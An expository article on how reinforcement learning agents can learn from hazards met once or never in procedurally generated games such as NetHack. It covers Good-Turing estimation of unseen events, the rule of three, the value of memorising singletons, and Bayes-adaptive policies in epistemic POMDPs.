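# Learning from situations an agent meets once or never in procedurally generated environments

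## Procedural generation and situations that do not repeat

Procedural generation is the building of a world by algorithm instead of by hand. Game designers have used it since about 1980 to give players a new map each time they start. Machine learning researchers adopted it because an agent that faces a new world in every run cannot succeed by memorising one. It also makes learning hard, because experience helps most when situations repeat. In these worlds they almost never do, so the agent must learn from situations that only resemble the present one. Dangers are especially hard to learn about. Some are so rare that an agent meets them once or never before they matter, and some are deadly, so the encounter the agent could have learned from also ends the run. Researchers have asked how an agent can still learn to handle such situations, and how much a few practice attempts, or earlier training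 on many related tasks, can help.

### Agents, episodes and seeds

Much of this research uses reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. At each step the world is in some state. The agent chooses an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that may be zero or negative. The rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it has observed is its policy, and one run from start to end is an episode. Training adjusts the policy so that the total reward of an episode rises on average. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity to maximise as

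$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where π is the policy, r_t the reward at step t, T the length of the episode, and γ a factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent seldom sees the whole state. In a dungeon it sees the room it stands in and not the monster behind the door, so a good policy has to use memory as well as the current view.

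In a procedurally generated world, a program called the generator builds a level from a number called the seed before the episode begins. Reusing a seed reproduces its level, and different seeds almost always produce different levels. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat the seed as a hidden "context" that changes only between episodes. Their standard example is Procgen, a set of arcade-style games from OpenAI. In the usual test, an agent trains on 200 fixed levels and is then evaluated on the full range of seeds.

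With MiniHack, a toolkit for building small test worlds, a designer can generate many different levels from a short description. *MiniHack the Planet* (Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues, 2021) includes a level description of about ten lines. It picks lava, water or ice at random. Twice, it draws a river of that terrain along a random line and places a random monster at a random spot. It then turns 5% of the floor into trees and places a staircase at random on the ten-by-ten grid. If the staircase and two different monsters can occupy any three different squares, there are 970,200 ways to place them, without counting the variation in the rivers, the trees or the choice of monsters.

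### NetHack

NetHack, a free game first released in 1987, does the same on a far larger scale. The player guides a hero, turn by turn, through a dungeon drawn in letters and symbols. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) turned the game into a research platform without changing its rules. The hero must go down through more than 50 generated levels, take the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom, escape with it through five very hard final levels, and offer it to a god. Death is permanent, and the next hero starts at the top of a different dungeon. The game has more than 450 items and 580 types of monster, the player has 93 possible actions, and a successful run takes at least tens of thousands of turns. The current version, 5.0, has 442,901 lines of code, according to *The Teleport Contest* (2026), a programming competition built around the game.

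People often need years to win NetHack for the first time, even with written guides. Küttler and colleagues would consider the game solved if a system won ten times in a row with random characters on new seeds, which they thought machine learning could not do for the foreseeable future. By autumn 2026, a language model had won a single game, as Kenny reported in *An LLM Beat NetHack* (2026), and *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) had described a search system that finds a winning path on nearly 80% of seeds.

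Küttler and colleagues judged it "highly unlikely" that a player would meet exactly the same situation twice. They inferred this from the fact that the game generates the content of each level afresh, and did not count repeats. The arithmetic of the ten-line MiniHack file makes their inference hard to doubt.

Exploration methods that rely on returning to earlier states are hard to use when situations do not repeat. Go-Explore was at the time the best method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that is the same in every run. It memorises sequences of actions that lead back to promising states and explores onward from there. NetHack generates a new dungeon for each game, so those states are not there to return to. Other methods give the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Küttler and colleagues expected such bonuses to fall short in NetHack, where nearly every state is unfamiliar,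 but in the same paper one of them raised the success rate of the monk, one of the game's character classes, at finding the stairs by almost 14 percentage points.

### What does repeat

The exact state does not come back, but the kinds of object and event in it often do, and the rules that govern them nearly always do. Medusa's Island, a level deep in NetHack's dungeon, illustrates the difference. Küttler and colleagues use it to show how the game's rules interlock. The hero has to cross water to reach the next staircase, and water rusts metal armour and wipes scrolls blank unless the hero has greased the armour and the bag. A kraken in the water can seize and drown the hero at once, but grease on the armour stops it from getting a grip. A cursed can of grease coats the hero's hands instead, and the weapon slips out of them. Magic can freeze the water into a path. Medusa waits on the far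 side, and her gaze turns anyone who meets it to stone. A towel over the eyes protects the hero, and a mirror can reflect the gaze back at her.

The exact state of this level differs in every game. The player-maintained NetHack Wiki page *Medusa's Island* lists four equally likely maps. The first has ten random monsters and five random traps in addition to its fixed inhabitants, and Medusa's position varies on two of the maps. Heroes also arrive with different equipment.

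Some kinds of monster appear on Medusa's island more often than others. Medusa is there in every game, and all four maps of the island have eels and jellyfish. According to NetHack Wiki, the game never creates krakens at random and puts them only in particular places, including a small pool on the fourth map. A player who reached the island ten times would expect to find that map two or three times.

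NetHack Wiki's *Medusa* gives the same defences against Medusa's gaze for every map: blindness, a reflecting shield or similar item, or a mirror. An agent that knows these defences and carries a towel to cover its eyes can therefore survive on an island whose exact layout it has never seen, provided it recognises where it is before it looks.

Rules learned about one kind of monster also apply to others, up to a point. NetHack Wiki's *Gaze attack* lists six monsters that harm through sight, including the floating eye, which paralyses a hero who strikes it. Blinding oneself protects against both the floating eye and Medusa. A mirror works against Medusa, but NetHack Wiki's *Floating eye* warns that using one on a floating eye can paralyse the creature while leaving the hero exposed to its gaze. An agent that learned from Medusa to rely on mirrors would therefore be paralysed when it struck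 a floating eye.

### New arrangement, rare kind, unknown rule

A situation can thus be new in different ways, and it matters a good deal which one an agent is facing.

| | Exact state | Kind of hazard | Rule behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrangement | New | Familiar | Known |
| Rare kind | New | Seldom or never met | Known |
| Unknown rule | New | Familiar or not | Not known |

In a new arrangement, the agent has met all the parts before, but never together. Kirk and colleagues call the ability to recombine known parts and rules systematicity. They separate it from extrapolation, where some feature of the new world lies outside the range seen in training. A new arrangement can still be dangerous. In NetHack, a hero who falls through a trap door past Medusa's Island and later climbs back up arrives in the room where Medusa is. Boender (2004), in *Nethack notes*, describes a game in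 which the hero wore a blindfold against Medusa and, on the level above, met a cockatrice, a monster that petrifies anyone who touches it. Boender killed it from a distance with daggers, then walked over the corpse with the blindfold still on. A hero who cannot see feels for objects on the floor. The player knew both dangers, but the defence against Medusa exposed the hero to the cockatrice.

Meeting a kraken is a rare kind of situation. An agent may play hundreds of games without meeting one and still know what to do, because it has read about krakens or has learned from giant eels, which also drown heroes and are more common. A kind of situation that has occurred exactly once in the agent's experience is called a singleton, and the agent has to judge how dangerous and how common it is from that one example. Rare kinds are hard to learn from reward alone, even when the rule is simple, because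 the right response so seldom changes the score that training hardly reinforces it.

An agent facing an unknown rule can't rely on experience or reading for the answer. In early versions of NetHack, Medusa lived in an ordinary room with no warning of the danger, and the wiki's editors suppose that many players died there without knowing what was coming. A new version can put experts back in that position. According to LWN's *NetHack 5.0.0 released* (2026), the latest version has more than 3,100 fixes and changes, and a veteran of the older game may run into some of them unprepared.

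The classification of a situation depends on the agent as much as on the world. The petrifying gaze is an unknown rule for a network trained from scratch, but at most a rare kind for a language model trained on the NetHack wiki. In their catalogue of 55 test environments, Kirk and colleagues list NetHack as varying only in its states, which means the rules are the same on every seed. An agent that plays long enough and remembers what happened will therefore gradually learn the rules it didn't know. In a world whose rules change with the seed, no amount of play will teach the agent all of them. Kirk and colleagues also point out that it is easy to design worlds where success in a new level is impossible without strong prior knowledge of that level, so any guarantee about unknown rules depends on an assumption about how new levels resemble old ones.

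### Zero-shot, few-shot and meta-learning

In zero-shot generalisation, an agent must perform in a new world without practising there first. For example, a NetHack agent trained on a thousand dungeons is tested on a single run through another one. Kirk and colleagues allow the agent to use its memory within that run. A common measure is the generalisation gap, which is performance on the training levels minus performance on new levels. Küttler and colleagues found that the gap in NetHack becomes narrow once training covers at least 1,000 seeds. A small gap does not necessarily indicate skill, because an agent that acts at random does equally badly on both sets of levels and has a gap of about zero.

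Few-shot adaptation means improving in a new world after a handful of examples or attempts. If NetHack rebuilt the same dungeon from the same seed for five heroes in a row, the second hero could walk around a trap door that the first fell through. Ordinary NetHack does not allow this because it generates a new dungeon after each death. One hero can pass on knowledge of the game's rules and the kinds of things in it, but not of the layout.

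Meta-learning is training on many tasks so that the agent learns new ones from little experience. Beck and colleagues describe two nested loops. The inner loop adapts the agent to one task over a trial of several episodes. The outer loop runs across many tasks and adjusts the inner loop so that it adapts better. In NetHack, a researcher could train an agent on thousands of altered copies of the game, with the powers of gaze, touch and bite dealt out differently among the monsters in each. Facts about one copy would be worthless in the next, but a habit of testing strange monsters from a distance would pay in all of them. The objective is

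$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_{K+1} + G_{K+2} + \dots + G_H\,\right].$$

θ stands for the settings that the outer loop learns, H is the number of episodes in a trial, and G with a subscript is the total discounted reward of the episode with that number. E is the average over the range of training tasks and the agent's trials in them. K is the number of episodes at the start of a trial that do not count. When K is large, the agent can learn to take risks early to gain information, because dying in those episodes does not lower its score. With K = 0, every death counts against the agent from the first episode, as in NetHack. Beck and colleagues note two drawbacks of this quick adaptation: the outer loop needs far more data than ordinary training, and an inner loop fitted to one range of tasks may do worse outside it.

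An agent can adapt without changing its network's weights. With in-context learning, it uses what is in its input or memory, as when a language model reads notes it wrote after an earlier death.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish the best that any agent could do under stated assumptions, but not whether a real game meets those assumptions. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause because the researcher changes one thing and holds the rest fixed, but they usually use small worlds. Tests on random seeds are less able to isolate a cause than they appear, because the seed sets everything at once and the researcher cannot choose what will be new about a level. Kirk and colleagues conclude that when training has drawn on the full range of seeds, a test on held-out seeds shows little more than that the agent has not memorised its levels. An agent can score well on average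 in such a test and still fail on every rare kind of level.

Studies show that people can learn from one or two examples, but people bring a lifetime of knowledge to the task, and it is difficult to say how much of the result is due to that knowledge. Benchmarks of repeated play directly measure whether an agent improves from one attempt to the next. Case reports of whole games are more realistic than small experiments, but a single win, such as the one Kenny describes, proves that winning is possible under those conditions and gives little evidence of how often it would happen again.

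A language model's score can also depend on its harness, the software that gives it observations, tools and memory. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar environments. The first harness kept only the notes the model chose to carry forward, while the second also preserved its reasoning between requests.

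## Theory: how often new situations appear and what one sighting teaches

Suppose a generator can produce 1,000 kinds of hazard. Each kind appears in an episode with probability 1 in 1,000, independently of the others, so an episode contains one hazard on average. An agent plays 1,000 episodes and forgets nothing.

The chance that a particular hazard never appears in 1,000 episodes is 0.999^1000, or about 0.368, so on average the agent misses about 368 of the 1,000 hazards. The chance of meeting a particular hazard exactly once is 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.999^999, which is also about 0.368, so on average another 368 hazards are singletons. The agent meets the remaining 264, on average, twice or more.

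After a thousand episodes, each of the 368 hazards the agent has not yet met has a 0.001 chance of appearing in the next episode. The expected number of new hazards in that episode is therefore 0.368, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^368, or about 31%.

How quickly more play helps an agent depends on how often each kind of hazard appears. A second generator might have 100 kinds that each appear in one episode in 200, and 5,000 that each appear in one in 10,000. An episode still contains one hazard on average, but half of all hazards now come from the very rare kinds. Statisticians call this a long tail, meaning many rare kinds that together make up a large share of what happens.

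| Episodes played | New hazards expected in the next episode, 1,000 equally rare kinds | The same, long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.456 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 0.303 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.184 |

### Estimating what is still missing

A real agent knows neither the number of hazards nor their frequencies. It can still estimate the total probability of everything that has not yet appeared in its sample, now called the missing mass. *The population frequencies of species* (Good, 1953) credits the formula for this estimate largely to Alan Turing. Good and Turing had worked on the problem while trying to break the Enigma cipher, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022).

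The derivation needs only a small trick. Remove one episode from the record and pretend that the others are all the agent has ever played. Which hazards in the removed episode would have been new? Exactly those that occur in no other episode, which are the singletons. Now do the same for every episode in turn. Each singleton counts once, in the episode where it appeared, so the average number of new hazards per removed episode is

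$$\hat{M} = \frac{F_1}{n},$$

where F₁ is the number of singletons and n the number of episodes. This is the Good-Turing estimate. In the example it is 368/1,000 = 0.368, the right answer, and the true frequencies appear nowhere in the calculation. With the long-tailed generator the agent would expect 456 singletons, and the estimate would again be right.

The estimate is slightly too high on average because removing an episode leaves n − 1 episodes instead of n. If hazard j has frequency p_j, the expected value of the estimate is the sum of p_j(1 − p_j)^(n−1), while the true expected number of new hazards is the sum of p_j(1 − p_j)^n. The difference is the sum of p_j²(1 − p_j)^(n−1), which is 0.0004 in the example.

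Good and Turing assumed that each observation belongs to one kind, as a trapped animal belongs to one species. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to observations that can have several features at once, as an episode can contain several hazards. The formula has the same form and estimates the expected number of new features in the next observation.

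Chance causes more of the estimate's error than its small bias does. In a single run of the 1,000-hazard example, the estimate typically misses the true value by about 0.027. When each observation shows exactly one kind, *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error after n observations between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n, which is a typical error of about 0.025 after 1,000 observations.

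That is good enough when the missing mass is a third, but not when it is tiny. Suppose very rare kinds together produce one new hazard per 1,000 episodes. After 1,000 episodes the agent will have seen one singleton on average, but in about 37% of runs it will have seen none and will estimate the risk at zero. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that, without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator's relative error is guaranteed to shrink to zero.

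### Deciding what counts as the same

In NetHack, an agent sees nearly every exact state only once, so if it counted exact states, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next state is new would be close to 1. That would be correct, but it wouldn't help the agent judge danger. For the estimate to be useful, someone has to decide which states to count as the same.

Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, let the user choose any set of "neighbours" for each possible observation. They proved that leaving out one observation at a time gives a good estimate of the chance that the next one will resemble nothing seen so far. With n observations, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, proved a similar result for the chance that the next observation will resemble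 something seen exactly once. Yi's bound on the typical error is about 0.15 after 1,000 observations and 0.05 after 10,000, for any distribution and any rule of similarity.

The user must choose the rule in advance, though, and the proofs don't guarantee that it is sensible. A rule that groups Medusa with the floating eye because both harm through sight will count them correctly but mislead an agent about mirrors.

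Only the new situations that the agent would handle badly may matter. Feldman and colleagues study a learner that has a general rule and memorises the exceptions. It goes wrong only when an example is new and the general rule fails on it. Counting only the singletons on which the general rule fails gives an estimate of how often that will happen. If an agent's habit of fighting from a distance would have dealt with 300 of its 368 singletons, the other 68 give an estimate of 0.068 badly handled new hazards per episode.

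This works if the agent chose its rule beforehand, but it can fail badly if the agent chose the rule by looking at the same episodes. Feldman and colleagues construct a learner whose general rule is wrong on exactly the examples that occurred once. Memorising those examples corrects every mistake, so the true error is zero, yet the singleton count gives an estimate of about 0.37. They show that the estimate becomes reliable as the sample grows if the learner chooses among sufficiently simple rules or if its choice depends only weakly on the sample.

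### What a clean record proves

An agent that has survived so far may want to know how safe it is. If a disaster has probability p per episode, the chance of n episodes without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After n trials without an event, a 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for n above 30, as a reminder that a complication can still occur even if a report records none.

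For an agent that has completed 1,000 episodes without a disaster, the bound is 0.3% per episode. If the risk were that high, the agent would have only a 5% chance of surviving another 1,000. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 episodes in total without a disaster.

The bound is a poor estimate because it can make a hazard the agent has never met look more common than one it has met once. In the 1,000-hazard example, the agent would put the first at up to 3/1,000 and the second at 1/1,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same problem in drug regulation, where the rule can overstate the frequency of side effects that no trial has observed. Adding up bounds makes the overestimate worse, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. At 0.003 each, the 368 hazards the agent has not met come to 1.1 new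 hazards per episode, three times the true figure. Good-Turing is much more accurate because it estimates the total directly.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to any use of such bounds in decisions, because caution at one step can backfire in a later calculation. It recommends starting from an honest prior, a probability distribution that expresses what one knew beforehand. This seems right for an agent that has read the NetHack wiki. The agent knows that krakens exist and roughly where, and it would discard that information if it treated meeting one like any other event that has not happened yet.

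The rule can also underestimate the risk when applied only to survivors. If 1,000 agents each face a 1% risk of permanent destruction per episode, about seven will be left after 500 episodes. Each survivor would calculate an upper bound of 0.6%, well below the true 1%. The rule requires choosing the agent before play begins, rather than because it survived.

### The same generator, the same player

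Both calculations assume that future episodes come from the same generator as past ones. This assumption matters most, and the record alone cannot establish it. If a new version of the game adds 50 monsters, the old singletons cannot be used to predict them. Similarly, 1,000 safe episodes on one version put no bound on the risk in the next.

An estimate of how often new situations appear also depends on the agent's behaviour staying the same. A weak agent that keeps dying on the third level of NetHack never sees Medusa's Island, however many games it plays. As it improves, it reaches deeper levels with new hazards, and the estimate it made as a weak player becomes increasingly out of date.

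Both methods also assume independent observations. Independent seeds make episodes roughly independent if the player does not change, but the steps within an episode are closely related. Suppose every hazard stays in view for ten steps once it appears. An agent that counts by step will then have no singletons and will estimate that nothing new remains, although the next episode still holds 0.368 new hazards on average. Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady (2026), in *Next-token functional estimation*, simulated a process that tends to stay in its current state and found that the error of Good-Turing hardly changed as the data grew. To address this, they remove both the observation under test and a window of observations after it. In a game, counting each hazard once per episode is simpler.

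Finally, neither calculation weights events by how harmful they are, so a new kind of fruit and a new kind of lethal gaze each add one to the count.

### What one sighting is worth

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives an argument for learning from examples that appear only once, such as a hazard seen a single time, when the data have a long tail. The traditional advice in machine learning is to be wary of this, since a learner that adapts to every oddity in its data may be fitting noise.

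Feldman's model is about classification. The data consist of many subgroups, such as species of bird photographed from particular angles, and the learner must give each example a label. It does not know in advance how common any subgroup is. It has only a prior over frequencies, and for some subgroups it cannot work out the label without seeing an example. The main theorem, in the form that concerns singletons, is

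$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{singletons the learner gets wrong}],$$

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}.$$

Here α is the frequency of a subgroup drawn at random from the prior. The ratio τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subgroup that appeared exactly once in n examples. A learner that ignores that single example will keep getting the subgroup wrong whenever it returns, which it should expect to happen with frequency τ₁.

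With 1,000 equally rare hazards, τ₁ is 0.001. An agent that learns nothing from its 368 singletons mishandles 0.368 more hazards per episode than it needs to. If it also mishandles every hazard it has never seen, its failures per episode double from 0.368 to 0.736. Feldman considers 50,000 examples from 50,000 subgroups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and each one the learner fails to fit adds 0.47/n to its error. With ten possible labels, a learner that guesses on singletons has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of roughly 15%.

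Fitting a singleton is useful because it may represent a subgroup that will recur. Feldman distinguishes "atypical" subgroups, with frequencies around 1/n, from "outliers", which are so rare that the learner will probably never meet them again. One of Feldman's test cases shows why a learner has to treat them alike. With n = 1,000, there are 500 kinds with a frequency of 1/1,000 and 500,000 kinds with a frequency of one in a million. After 1,000 draws, the learner should have about 184 singletons of the more common sort and 500 outliers. Fitting the 184 lowers the error by 0.184, while fitting the 500 outliers lowers it by only 0.0005. Because the learner can't tell the two sorts apart from the data, it has to fit all 684 to be sure of fitting the 184.

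The argument fails if the 500 more common kinds are replaced with 25 kinds that each have a frequency of 1 in 50. The learner will have met all 25 many times, so its singletons will be the 500 outliers, and fitting every one of them gains 0.0005. Feldman proves more generally that when no subgroup has a frequency near 1/n, ignoring singletons loses almost nothing, however many there are. An agent therefore can't tell whether singletons are worth remembering by counting them, as Good-Turing does, because their value depends on the shape of the frequency distribution's tail.

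The argument also requires that the lesson from one example carry over to the rest of its subgroup, a condition Feldman calls coupling. Learning in a procedurally generated world depends on this condition, because an agent can use lessons about kinds of hazard in the next dungeon, but not lessons about layouts. Feldman shows that coupling holds for nearest-neighbour methods when subgroups form tight clusters, and for some linear classifiers. He expects it to hold for deep networks but does not prove it.

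The lesson drawn from one sighting also has to be right. When labels are noisy, Feldman multiplies the added error from ignoring a singleton by the observed label's margin in probability over the next most likely label. One death in a game often has several possible causes. If the hero ate a strange corpse, drank from a fountain and then died, the margin between the two explanations may be close to zero, and a firm rule against fountains may do more harm than good.

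Experiments support the argument, though in image recognition rather than games. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) looked for training images whose labels a network had memorised, meaning that the network labelled an image correctly only if that image was in its training set. Some of these images were mislabelled or very odd. Others were unusual but correctly labelled, and memorising them significantly improved accuracy on similar-looking test images. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a learner with new combinations of them. That would matter for dangers whose parts are each familiar, such as the blindfolded hero's cockatrice.

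Memorising singletons does not help an agent with kinds of situation it has never seen. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply the Good-Turing idea to facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a language model to give false answers on at least 20% of birthdays just after its initial training. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors. An agent in a dungeon can sometimes do something similar by backing away from a hazard, if it has time.

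### Learning from average reward

Feldman's learner sees the right label next to each example, but a reinforcement learning agent usually sees only its score. It learns slowly from this when losses are rare and large.

Let one hazard cost 1,000 points and occur with probability 0.001, and let X be the loss in an episode. The mean is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, and the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = 0.001 \times 1000^2 - 1^2 = 999,$$

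so the standard deviation is about 31.6, for a mean of 1. The standard error of an average over n episodes is 31.6/√n. After 1,000 episodes it is still as large as the mean itself, and reducing it to a tenth of the mean takes about 100,000 episodes. Compare a loss of 2 points that occurs in half of all episodes. Its mean is also 1, but its variance is 1, and 100 episodes give the same precision.

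A precaution that lowers the score by 0.5 points per episode but prevents the loss entirely is plainly worth taking. But an agent that plays 1,000 episodes without it has a 37% chance of never suffering the loss, in which case it will conclude that the precaution is a waste. After 5,000 episodes, the average loss is still below 0.5 points per episode for about 12% of agents, and after 10,000, for about 3%. People who learn from their own experience have the same sampling problem.

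Many learning algorithms move an estimate a small step towards each new result instead of keeping a full average, so old results gradually lose their influence. With a step of 1%, a single loss of 1,000 raises the estimate by 10, which is ten times the true mean. The estimate then decays by 1% per episode, falling to about 0.5 after 300 episodes without a loss. Since the next loss is on average 1,000 episodes away, the estimate is below half the true mean about three-quarters of the time. A step of 0.01% makes the estimate steadier, but it then takes about 10,000 episodes to adjust to most of a change in the true mean.

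The same difficulty affects testing. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, note that checking a policy against rare, high-stakes events can take too many trials to be practical. A designer who controls the generator can make the rare event more common and give each occurrence less weight. This is the idea behind importance sampling, which *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) reviews.

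An agent without that control does better with precautions that work against many hazards at once. If each of the 1,000 hazards loses the agent 1,000 points, the total loss per episode has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 1,000, so about 100 episodes are enough to estimate the mean to within a tenth. The agent can therefore learn a general habit, such as keeping an escape route open, from average reward about a thousand times faster than it can learn the defence against any single hazard, provided the habit protects against all of them.

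## Theory: acting well in a world not yet identified

An agent comes to two bridges that look the same. One will collapse under it, and which one differs from world to world. Crossing earns 10 points and dying loses 100. The agent can also refuse to cross, which earns nothing, or throw a heavy test stone onto one of the bridges, which loses 1 point. If that bridge collapses, the other one is safe.

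| | Left bridge safe | Right bridge safe | Average, if equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross left | 10 | −100 | −45 |
| Cross right | −100 | 10 | −45 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test, then cross | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Testing is best unless the agent is already almost certain which bridge is safe. If b is its probability that the left bridge is safe, crossing left earns 10b − 100(1 − b) = 110b − 100 on average. That exceeds the 9 earned by testing only when b is above 109/110, about 99.1%.

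Now suppose the left bridge was safe on every training level. Crossing left earned 10 each time and testing first earned 9, so an algorithm that maximises training reward trains the agent to cross without throwing the stone, even if the agent threw it a few times early on. More training on the same levels strengthens this habit. If either bridge may be the bad one on new levels, the agent's average reward falls from 10 to −45.

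A milder version can happen by chance. Suppose the left bridge is bad on 2% of all levels. Testing is then the better policy, averaging 9 points compared with 7.8 for always crossing left. But a training set of 200 levels has about a 9% chance of containing at most one level with a bad left bridge, and always crossing left scores higher on such a set.

### How a fully observed game becomes a partly observed one

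Varied training levels don't always solve the problem. Suppose the left bridge is safe on half of the 200 levels, and each level has a different painting on the wall. The agent can memorise which bridge is safe for each painting, earn 10 on every training level and never throw a stone. On a new level it has to guess from a painting it has never seen. Even if the paintings follow some rule, the agent would have to predict the safe bridge from new paintings with over 99.1% accuracy to do better than by throwing a stone.

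Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) make this argument in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* with the example of a robot that feeds otters. In a new zoo, the robot can peek through the enclosure windows, which finds the otters 95% of the time, or follow a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where they are. It can learn to read every training map perfectly, so standard training favours the map. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, peeking would have been better. Although the map contains all the information needed, the otters' location is effectively hidden from the robot because it has seen too few maps to know how to read them all.

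A world in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action is a Markov decision process, or MDP. If the agent sees only part of the state, it is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues show that limited training turns an MDP into a POMDP. Let D be what the agent saw in training, and let P(M | D) be the probability it should then give to each possible version M of the game. Each M describes the whole game, including the levels the agent has not seen. A test episode works as if someone drew M from this distribution and kept it secret. They call the result an epistemic POMDP, because what is hidden comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. The quantity to maximise is

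$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi, M}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right]\right].$$

This equals the expected test score if the agent's prior is right, meaning that the true game is drawn from the distribution the agent started with.

The setting resembles meta-learning, but *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) points out a difference. In meta-learning, the tasks vary according to a distribution fixed in advance, whereas an epistemic POMDP has one true game and the variation is only among the games the agent considers possible.

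The best policy for this objective can look odd in training. Ghosh and colleagues gave an agent pictures of clothing to label, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess and up to 20 guesses per picture. After training on 10,000 pictures, a standard agent gave one fixed answer to each picture. When that answer was wrong on a new picture, the agent repeated it until it ran out of guesses. Versions that changed their answer after a mistake did just as well in training and better on new pictures.

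Suppose an agent thinks there is a 90% chance that a picture shows a shirt and a 10% chance that it shows a coat. If it always answers "shirt", it makes 20 mistakes when the picture shows a coat, for an average of 0.1 × 20 = 2. If it tries "coat" after "shirt" fails, it averages 0.1 mistakes. An agent that cannot remember its guesses does best by choosing at random, and Ghosh and colleagues show that it should choose each label in proportion to the square root of its probability. Here that means answering "shirt" 75% of the time and "coat" 25%, for an average of 0.6 mistakes. In training, the agent knows every label, so memory and randomness don't help.

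They also prove two results that matter for rare hazards. First, a policy can be the best possible in 99% of worlds and still do worse than acting at random. If an action earns 1 in those worlds but loses 200 in the rest, it loses 1.01 on average, and tossing a coin between that action and doing nothing loses half as much. Second, the best policy overall may consist of actions that are not the best in any world. Throwing the stone is an example, since an agent that knew which world it was in would never do it. So a vote among agents that are each expert in one world would never choose such a test.

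### Acting on a belief

The standard way to describe the best policy is to make the agent's belief part of the state. The belief b gives a probability to every world M. After the agent takes action a in state s and sees the next state s′ and reward r, Bayes' rule updates the belief:

$$b'(M) \propto b(M)\, P_M(s', r \mid s, a).$$

Worlds that made the observation likely gain weight, and the others lose it. The value of a state and belief together is then

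$$V(s, b) = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim b}\left[\,r + \gamma V(s', b')\,\right].$$

This is the Bayes-adaptive formulation, and a policy that always picks the maximising action is Bayes-optimal. Information has value here because the right-hand side includes the belief b′. At the bridges, with γ = 1, crossing at once is worth −45. Throwing the stone gives a reward of −1 but makes the agent certain which bridge is right, so it can then get a reward of 10, for a total of 9. The agent therefore needs no separate curiosity bonus to run the test. It will also decline a test that is too unreliable. If the stone pointed to the right bridge only with probability q, testing and trusting the result would be worth 110q − 101, which is better than refusing to cross, worth 0, only when q is above 91.8%.

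*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) proves that an agent loses nothing by not knowing the hidden state if and only if some single action is best in every case it still considers possible. If a third, sound bridge stood beside the other two, the agent could take it without knowing which of the other two was bad. When no single action is best in all the possible worlds, some loss is unavoidable. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls this loss irreducible regret. It is the difference in score between an agent that knows its level and the best agent that doesn't. In the bridge example, it is 1 point with the stone and 10 points without it.

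Exact Bayes-optimal policies can be computed only for the simplest problems, because the agent would have to track every possible world and plan for every belief it might hold.

### Why meta-training approximates Bayesian inference

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains how a network with memory can approximate this calculation without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. Each round of training clears the network's memory, draws a world from the training distribution and lets the network act in it, without revealing which world it is. An optimiser then adjusts the weights to improve the average score over many rounds.

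Their simplest case is predicting the tosses of a coin whose bias is drawn afresh each round, with every bias equally likely. Among rounds that begin with three heads and one tail, the next toss comes up heads two times in three, because coins biased towards heads produce this start more often. The best prediction is therefore a 2/3 probability of heads. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, (h + 1)/(n + 2) for h heads in n tosses, but the network can reach it just by fitting frequencies. To do so, it must keep a summary of past tosses in its memory, and for the coin the counts of heads and tails are enough.

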